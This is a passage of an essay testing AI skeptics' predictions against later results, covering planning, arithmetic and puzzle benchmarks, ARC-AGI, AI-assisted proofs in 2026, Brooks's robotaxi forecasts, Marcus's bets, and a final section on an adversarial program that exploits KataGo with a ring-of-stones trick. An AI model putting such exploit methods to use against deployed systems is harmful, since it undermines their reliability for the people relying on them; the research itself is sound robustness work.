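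In June 2022 Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, which answered four correctly, one doubtfully and one wrongly. He also tried similar new prompts in *My Bet*, to check that OpenAI had not merely patched the published ones. Davis and Marcus (2022) then ran 80 examples in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* and found that the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent. They objected that Alexander had tested only earlier failures, so he could not have noticed where the model had got worse. For example, on a prompt in which two of six frogs leave a log and three join, the old version correctly gave seven, but the new one gave five.

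GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested it on 15 of the Marcus problems, and it answered all of them correctly.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus argued that such repairs miss the point. Particular examples would go away, he said, but the models would remain unreliable because they have no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in GPT-4 within a day, though he allowed that it might take "three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one". He would probably have won, but two people who are good at finding failures can find plenty even in a system that is right 99 times out of 100. He would have run a greater risk of being wrong if he had forecast how often GPT-4 would fail on a type of question described beforehand.

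Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a riskier prediction in a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. If someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however large it was. By 2023 chatbots were correctly saying that the object would move. Perhaps nobody had ever written the fact down explicitly, but a model can presumably infer it from the many mentions of trays, trolleys and ships' cabins.

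When LeCun returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he based his argument on the quantity of data. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A large model is trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a fiftieth as much, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it. The comparison does not identify any question that a model will get wrong. It also does not show that common sense depends on all those visual bytes, since Madeleine, the blind woman whose case Dreyfus discussed, had common sense without them.

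### Fresh variants of old tests

When a model passes a test that earlier models failed, skeptics often reply that the answers were in its training data. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022, noting that companies keep their training data secret. The suspicion is reasonable. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) says that OpenAI published GPT-4's results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and denied that any of the problems had been in the training data. An outside programmer then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the easy problems he tried from before 2021 but none of ten recent easy ones.

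The same reply is less convincing for the cranberry juice prompt. As a commenter on the GPT-4 post pointed out, the published discussions contained GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that copied them would get the questions wrong again. Another commenter reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. Two prompts are very few, but rewording is the right kind of test, because a model that has only memorised a published question should do much worse on a new one of equal difficulty. A skeptic who keeps blaming the training data after the model passes new questions is making an ad hoc rescue.

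New variants of the tests have sometimes supported the skeptics. In *Tests of Awkward Questions*, Davis (2023) gave a late version of GPT-3 six new stories meant to contain no awkward questions. It found one in five of the six. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had put the rate of such false alarms at 0.2. At that rate, the chance of five or more false alarms in six stories would be 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶, or about 0.0016. Davis concluded that his examples must differ systematically from Kosinski's.

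The same version of GPT-3 failed another new test, but GPT-4 passed it. Psychologists test children's grasp of other people's beliefs by asking where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* describes a variant with a computer file and two folders, written so that it would not match anything on the web. GPT-4 correctly answered that the character, Alice, would look in the original folder, while GPT-3 chose the folder the file had been moved to. A skeptic could therefore have been right about GPT-3 but wrong to expect GPT-4 to fail too.

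Skeptics also reply that a model can give right answers for the wrong reasons. New questions alone cannot settle this, because the trick that produced the earlier answers may work on them too. The skeptic has to identify the trick and predict where it will fail. Niven and Kao, whom Bender and Koller cite, did this in 2019. They suspected that BERT, a Google language model, was succeeding at a test of argument by spotting telltale words such as "not". They added a negated version of each example, so that these words no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. Bender's hypothesis about likely next words could gain similar support if somebody identified the patterns that current models rely on and predicted which questions the models would get wrong as a result.

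## What became of the claims that language models cannot reason?

Other researchers have tested reasoning with Niven and Kao's approach, which is to guess what shortcut a model uses and predict where it will fail. They suspect that a language model answers a question by matching it to similar text from its training. If so, the model should fail when a problem keeps the same logic but looks unfamiliar. People who think the models reason should expect it to succeed, so the test could show either side to be wrong.

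In September 2024, while this work was going on, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding steps that lead to correct answers.

### Planning with renamed blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that ordinary language models are "approximate retrievers" that can recall and adapt plans they have encountered but cannot work out a new plan from the rules of a problem. His group released PlanBench, a planning benchmark, in 2022. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. The standard set has 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps.

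Every problem also has a reworded version, called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "attack" means picking up a block from the table and "object a craves object b" means that block A is on top of block B. The rules are the same. The new words should greatly affect a program that recalls similar text, but not one that reasons from the rules. A more extreme version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits.

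*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview about a week after its release and compared it with ordinary language models and with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program.

| Share of problems solved | Ordinary words | Mystery words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary language model | 62.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
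| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary models failed as the retrieval theory predicts. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised problems back into blocks, it solved only 10 percent of them. This is one of the best results for skeptics of language models.

o1-preview's score on random strings is hard to explain as retrieval, since nobody had written about blocks in those words. Kambhampati's group accepted that o1 was something new, which they called a large reasoning model, and described it as an "approximate reasoner". But in the group's tests, it solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger problems that take at least 20 steps. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it labelled 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group's longer study, reports the same pattern in Logistics, another kind of planning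 problem.

Putting o1 in a new category had some justification. The group had aimed its claim at "standard" language models, and OpenAI itself presented o1 as the start of a new series. But the exemption made the claim much less useful for forecasting whether AI systems would soon be able to plan, which is what people wanted to know. The limit on the standard problems lasted about two years, and the retrieval theory gave no reason to expect that more training of a different kind would get a language model past it.

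Valmeekam and colleagues also asked for tests that take cost and guarantees into account. Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second per problem, cost almost nothing and was always right, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred. These differences matter to anyone choosing a planner, but they don't measure whether the model can plan, since a person would also do worse than Fast Downward.

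The group's more promising idea was to pair a language model with a verifier, a program that checks each plan and sends it back if it is wrong. Such a pair had already solved 82 percent of a sample of ordinary Blocksworld problems without a reasoning model. This suggests that language models will do best where a program can check their work, a prediction that others can test.

In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as a strong conventional planner on problems like those in a planning competition. Renaming everything in the problems still lowered its performance, but by less than it had for earlier models.

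### School mathematics with changed numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same reasoning to arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). By then the best models solved about 95 percent of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. But the questions had been public for years, so the models might have been remembering them. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with additional conditions, and another set with a remark irrelevant to the answer.

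In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
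| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic. The results from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the researchers had used the wrong statistical test. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree, but they acknowledge that their results would not be statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions. Adding conditions to the problems sharply lowered the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview's.

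The irrelevant remarks are stronger evidence, because every model did worse when they were added. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview applied the 10 percent reduction and answered $261.90. School problems seldom include irrelevant facts, so a model may have learned to use every number in a problem. Pupils may have learned the same habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that changed names would not confuse a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils.

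They also predicted that more training data would not improve reasoning. Showing two small models eight solved examples with irrelevant remarks had not helped them, and training one small model on harder problems had not helped it with even harder ones. Their own table already gave reason to doubt the prediction, since the irrelevant remark lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 67 points and o1-preview's by 19. One would expect that difference if distraction were a weakness that fades as models improve, rather than a sign that they lack logic altogether.

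### Tower of Hanoi and the collapse in accuracy

Four of the six people who wrote GSM-Symbolic also worked on the next test, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), so here a group of skeptics revised its own claim. The group still suspected pattern matching, but it switched from school problems to puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.

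Reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger ones. Their accuracy on Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They mostly failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. Telling them how to solve Tower of Hanoi made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

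The best-known reply came within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it together with the AI model Claude Opus, which he credits with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- A full list of moves for 13 or more disks may not fit into the longest answer a model can give.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the test had marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible.
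- Several models could write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen ran only a few trials of this.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at about move 40 of 255, long before the model reached its output limit. Lawsen agreed that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that models cut their answers short because they predict that the full answers would be too long. That can explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move near the beginning.

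In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The original paper was therefore right about Tower of Hanoi but misleading about River Crossing, because the puzzle's difficulty did not come from the number of pairs.

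A collapse can also come from small slips adding up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing L moves without a mistake is p to the power L. For p = 0.999, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A sharp collapse is therefore poor evidence about reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sudden drops. They argued that a system with genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But the formula above, which they also give, produces a steep drop even though the model is equally good at every move. A detail reported by Shojaee and colleagues supports a better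 argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. Independent slips would not tend to come sooner in a larger puzzle.

If slips are the main problem, checking each move should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split Tower of Hanoi into single moves and gave each to a fresh copy of a small language model, which saw only the current position. They repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

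1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each move right, a single copy will probably fail within the first hundred moves or so. If copies vote on each move until one answer leads by three votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in 970,000. With a lead of four, it falls to about one in 96 million. The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a lead of four would give about a 99 percent chance of a perfect run. Meyerson and colleagues' system did complete all the moves without an error, but the researchers had divided up the task for the model.

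Voting works only if the mistakes are mostly random. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that in Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, models get nearly every move right but go wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. On those moves, more votes only confirm the wrong answer. Here too the researchers supplied the strategy, and they had the model look eight moves ahead when the votes disagreed. With 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80 percent of runs using this method, while voting on single moves never succeeded. Different models also failed on different moves, which suggests that the obstacle is specific to each model rather than a general limit on such models.

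A model can also avoid most of the slips by writing a program to do the work. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models still collapse on long chains of steps when they work without tools, but do much better when they can run code.

Shojaee and colleagues had refused to let the models use tools. They compared it to using software in an examination on integration, and cited Searle's Chinese Room to show that using tools well need not involve understanding. Papert warned in 1968 about this shift from what a machine can do to what it understands. Testing a model without tools is fair, but a failure without them does not show that the same model would fail with them.

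Their reply does contain one claim about capability. They asked, rhetorically, how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it cannot reliably carry out a series of steps on its own. The question had an answer by the end of 2026.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. His skepticism is therefore compatible with very skilful machines, and a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence.

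He designed his test, now called ARC-AGI, so that practice would not help. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. The test uses rules that the solver has not seen before, but the tasks require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes.

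Language models did badly on Chollet's ARC benchmark for five years, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of it in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public tasks, but not on the hidden ones used for the score. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. He had argued that just making language models larger would not be enough, and he could point out that o3 was not just larger but had been trained to reason. Kambhampati's group had made much the same distinction for o1.

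Chollet also predicted that, even with a great deal of computing, o3 would probably score under 30 percent on the second version of the test, which was already in preparation. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which used less computing than the one tested in December, scored about 3 percent. The prediction was not very daring, since Chollet had seen early results, but few other skeptics have named a system and a score in advance.

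Models reached high scores on the second version much faster than on the first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50 percent in December 2025, and Google reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, still put language models below 20 percent, a figure that was already out of date, and concluded from it that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal challenges".

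The organisers had announced a third version by then. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their report on the previous year's contest, describes the new version as the first major change of format since 2019. The grids become games without instructions, and players must discover the rules and how to win by experiment. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six early games with eight to ten levels each, where every new level adds something to learn. Players scored by completing levels, and the number of actions they used broke ties.

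*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' paper on the finished test, explains that even carefully designed fixed sets of puzzles become less useful as tests once developers train models on material aimed at them. It calls the new version the only general test of its kind that AI had not largely solved as of March 2026. Several generations of models have appeared since, so this is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

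ARC-AGI's successive versions are better described as announced refinements than as moved goalposts. The definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, the organisers announced each new version before models had mastered the previous one, and Chollet gave o3 credit when it succeeded. Counting actions also brings the test closer to the theory, which is about how efficiently a system learns. The first two versions mostly measured whether a system could solve a task. If a model learned new games in as few actions as a person, Chollet could not easily attribute that to practice.

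Current models' failures on a new version of the benchmark are still weak evidence, because the designers choose tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Chollet has said he would admit defeat once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is more than most skeptics offer, but the condition has no deadline, and a few odd tasks could prevent it from being met long after those tasks had stopped mattering.

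### The mathematics of 2026

All four tests use problems that are easy for people, or at least easy to explain. In November 2026, AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes thin out irregularly as numbers grow, but a formula estimates how many lie below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis sets a tight limit on how wrong that estimate can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

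On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and found that all the steps were valid. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent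 checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

Claude worked with Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge said he first had the search deal with an easier case, then steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of many products, some added and some subtracted. The permanent is the same sum with every product added. The determinant has a shortcut that keeps the number of additions and multiplications manageable as the table grows, and the proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist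 Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

These proofs refute the claim that language models can only repeat reasoning they have seen. Mirzadeh and colleagues had defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and stressed novelty to exclude memorised solutions. Neither result had been proved before, so the models had no proof to memorise. A skeptic can reply that the models recombined steps from older proofs, but mathematicians do this too, and the reply is compatible with any future result.

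The proofs also answer the question Shojaee and colleagues asked about complex code. A Lean proof is code, and a single invalid step in the 17 million lines would make the check fail. Models that make mistakes in a long list of disk moves can evidently take part in much longer and harder work when something catches their errors. So the collapse on Tower of Hanoi was a poor guide to what AI systems as a whole could soon do.

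Some readers of Lucas and Penrose concluded that machines will never match human mathematicians at research. That conclusion has held up no better, though Lucas's own narrower claim has not been refuted.

Several narrower claims are unaffected. Lean can check mathematical proofs, so these results do not show that a model working without a checker has become reliable over thousands of steps. Kambhampati's advice to pair models with verifiers looks better after these results, and a skeptic could still predict slower progress in work that no program can check, such as planning a hospital or a military campaign. The results do not undermine Chollet's definition of intelligence either, because a proof that takes a great deal of training and computing may show high skill without showing that the system learns as efficiently as a person does.

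Some mathematicians will want more from a proof than certainty. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A skeptic might conclude that AI can find proofs but cannot explain them. That would be a new claim about what AI can do, and it would be easy to test if the skeptic named a year before which no AI system will turn the 17 million lines into a proof a mathematician can follow.

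## Which skeptical predictions came true?

At least one prominent skeptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, has put dates on his predictions since 2018. Brooks, who belongs to the slow-adoption family, once directed MIT's AI laboratory, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions, covering self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space flight. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) remarked that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstrations. He promised to score the tables every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95.

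A skeptic can be right that a technology will spread slowly or that a flaw will persist, even while capabilities grow fast. Only a prediction that progress will stop directly concerns a plateau in capabilities.

### Brooks's scorecard

In most of his entries, Brooks predicts that something will happen no earlier than a given year. In others he predicts that it will happen by a given year, and in a few he writes "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) counted 14 correct predictions and one that was too pessimistic, with space flight included. He went through all the tables again in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). If space flight is left out and each date is counted separately, his comments over the years add up to 15 hits, two misses and one disputed case. He also declared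 five later dates safe before they arrived.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | Hit, and there is still no such lane |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Hit, with three cities at the start of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Declared safe in advance |
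| Taxi service that picks up and drops off anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | Disputed |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | Not before 2021 | Miss, too pessimistic |
| Agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Hit, by his own reading |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | Hit |
| Widely used talking agent that keeps long-term context | 2025 | Miss, too optimistic |

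Brooks grades himself strictly on the last entry. He says language models still lack a proper memory of past events, but several chatbots can now recall earlier conversations, so a more generous judge might have counted his prediction as correct.

Three of Brooks's correct predictions, two about reserved freeway lanes and one about a garage where cars park themselves, are nearly worthless as tests because hardly anybody tried to build these things. Brooks had expected roads to be adapted to driverless cars, but companies put the cars on ordinary streets instead. His dates held even though he was wrong about how the technology would arrive, and he conceded that he might have been projecting his own solution onto the industry.

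The taxi predictions are much better, because they follow from the core claim of the slow-adoption family, that institutions, safety demands and infrastructure determine how quickly AI is adopted, and because optimists had publicly committed to the opposite view. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives were making in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

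His record on language models is weaker. On 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, Brooks told his readers to "calm down". He wrote that large language models "may find a niche" but were not a foundation for general intelligence, and that their novelty would wear off. A year later he named them as the "next big thing" that he had predicted for 2023 to 2027. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea in 2018 that it would be language models. He is right that the key paper was already in print in 2017, as he had predicted.

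But he predicted something beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and language models are networks of this kind. In January 2022 he rejected two or three other candidates for the next big thing because they came out of the deep-learning tradition. By that standard it has not arrived, though his prediction runs until the end of 2027.

### Waymo and the meaning of "driverless"

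The disputed prediction is Brooks's claim that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's driverless-taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Brooks (2025) introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he had said would take much longer but that depend on people behind the scenes, and he did not mark the taxi prediction as a plain miss.

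Waymo does depend on human help. Staff in a control centre can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers come to close doors that passengers have left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and waiting cars blocked junctions.

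This could be an ad hoc rescue, but Brooks has a partial defence. He wrote in January 2019, well before Waymo's San Francisco service could count against him, that a driverless service means no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". However, Waymo's remote helpers give advice and do not steer. In July 2026 Brooks also relaxed the standard for his prediction about 50 cities, agreeing to count Waymo-style services because there were still far too few of them to refute it. A passenger in 2018 reading the words "driverless taxi service" would probably have accepted what Waymo now offers, so the 2032 prediction looks wrong.

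Brooks has since made a testable prediction that the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis make money. It is one of his five new predictions for the decade to 2036. If Waymo becomes solidly profitable while its cars need human help as often as they do now, the distinction he drew will turn out not to matter much.

By late 2026 Waymo was a large business with a serious regulatory problem. In October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

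The cars also crash less than people do. In January 2025 Brooks wrote, with several companies in mind, that the promised safety of self-driving cars was "not holding up with real data". In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

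California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The company said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that no car hit anything. It then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas, five of which had allowed freeway driving. Slow-adoption skeptics expect regulators to interrupt a technology this way even when its average safety record is good.

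Brooks's prediction that Waymo would not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he expected. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and argued that it could not grow fivefold in 2027. It reached 13 areas in 2026, or 15 cities by Paoletto's count. Growing by the same factor again would bring it to between 34 and 45 by the end of 2027.

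### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus makes fewer dated long-range predictions than Brooks, but he makes forecasts every year. His best-known claim is the title of his March 2022 Nautilus essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling, or training models with more computing power, data and parameters, might stop producing gains. Those gains were also measured by how well a model predicts text, which he considered different from understanding it. He thought neural networks would remain unreliable until researchers combined them with symbolic methods.

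Marcus's essay predicted that progress was about to stop, and that prediction failed. GPT-4 appeared a year later and solved the prompts he had used to show GPT-3's mistakes, and reasoning models followed. Because he had set no date and named no task, he could reply that the later gains came partly from new kinds of training and from tools that run code, not from size alone. This reply has some merit. His other prediction, that progress would require combining neural networks with symbolic systems, has fared better. Lean, a symbolic checker, verified the AI-written proofs of 2026, which fits that view. But a network wrote the symbols, and his hard core had implied that networks without built-in symbolic machinery would be bad at that.

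The essay was right as a forecast that language models would keep making things up. Marcus repeated this forecast for 2024 and also predicted that seven to ten companies would have models at the level of GPT-4, that nobody would make a massive advance, and that profits would be modest. He later judged that these predictions had held up well. Most had, but the o3 result on the ARC test, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and Chollet called a breakthrough, is hard to reconcile with the prediction of no massive advance.

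Predictions that a flaw will persist are usually safe. A single invented court case is enough to show that models still make things up, so the prediction would still be true even if they did so a hundred times less often.

Marcus has taken more risk with bets. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and his *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes how an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the stake. Musk did not take the bet, and 2025 ended without such a system. Marcus also forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of a human mind, would not arrive in 2025, and later forecast the same for 2026. The 2025 forecast is somewhat novel because it contradicted Musk's, but not very, since most AI researchers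 would have agreed with Marcus.

### The bet with Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, did accept a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Marcus list ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide.

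Brundage risks ten times as much as he can win, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if he is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that AI will complete at least eight tasks. It is worthwhile for Marcus if he thinks the chance of seven or fewer is above about 9 percent. The bet therefore tests Brundage's optimism more severely than Marcus's skepticism.

The tasks include following a new film without inventing anything, writing legal briefs with no made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. Three require work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement. The other seven are not enough for Brundage to win, so AI must manage at least one of these three.

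The bet has a year to run. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is relevant to two of its tasks but doesn't clearly settle either. One requires an AI to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, but Claude's proof was new. The other, the Nobel-level task, rules out much human help, and Levent Alpöge steered Claude's search. An early forecast from 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83 percent chance, but it predates the mathematics of November 2026.

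The same page also reports that Metaculus forecasters see a 96 percent chance that, before 2030, AI will do more than two of the five tasks Marcus proposed for a bet with Elon Musk. Musk had written in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered to bet against him. Musk would win if AI could do three of the tasks. The forecasters therefore expected Marcus to be right that AI would not do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, but almost certainly wrong that it would not do three of five before 2030.

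### Weak spots in strong systems

Skeptics also claim that AI systems are brittle, meaning that they perform very well and then fail badly on inputs that a person would handle easily. Dreyfus derived something like this from his theory in 1992, when he wrote that nobody could count on a neural network to generalise as a person does.

The most striking confirmation of a skeptical prediction comes from Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. The second program beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games, although human amateurs could beat it.

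The attacking program won mainly by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help.

In 2024 members of the same group tested three defences: training KataGo on positions with rings, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defence, usually with another kind of ring.

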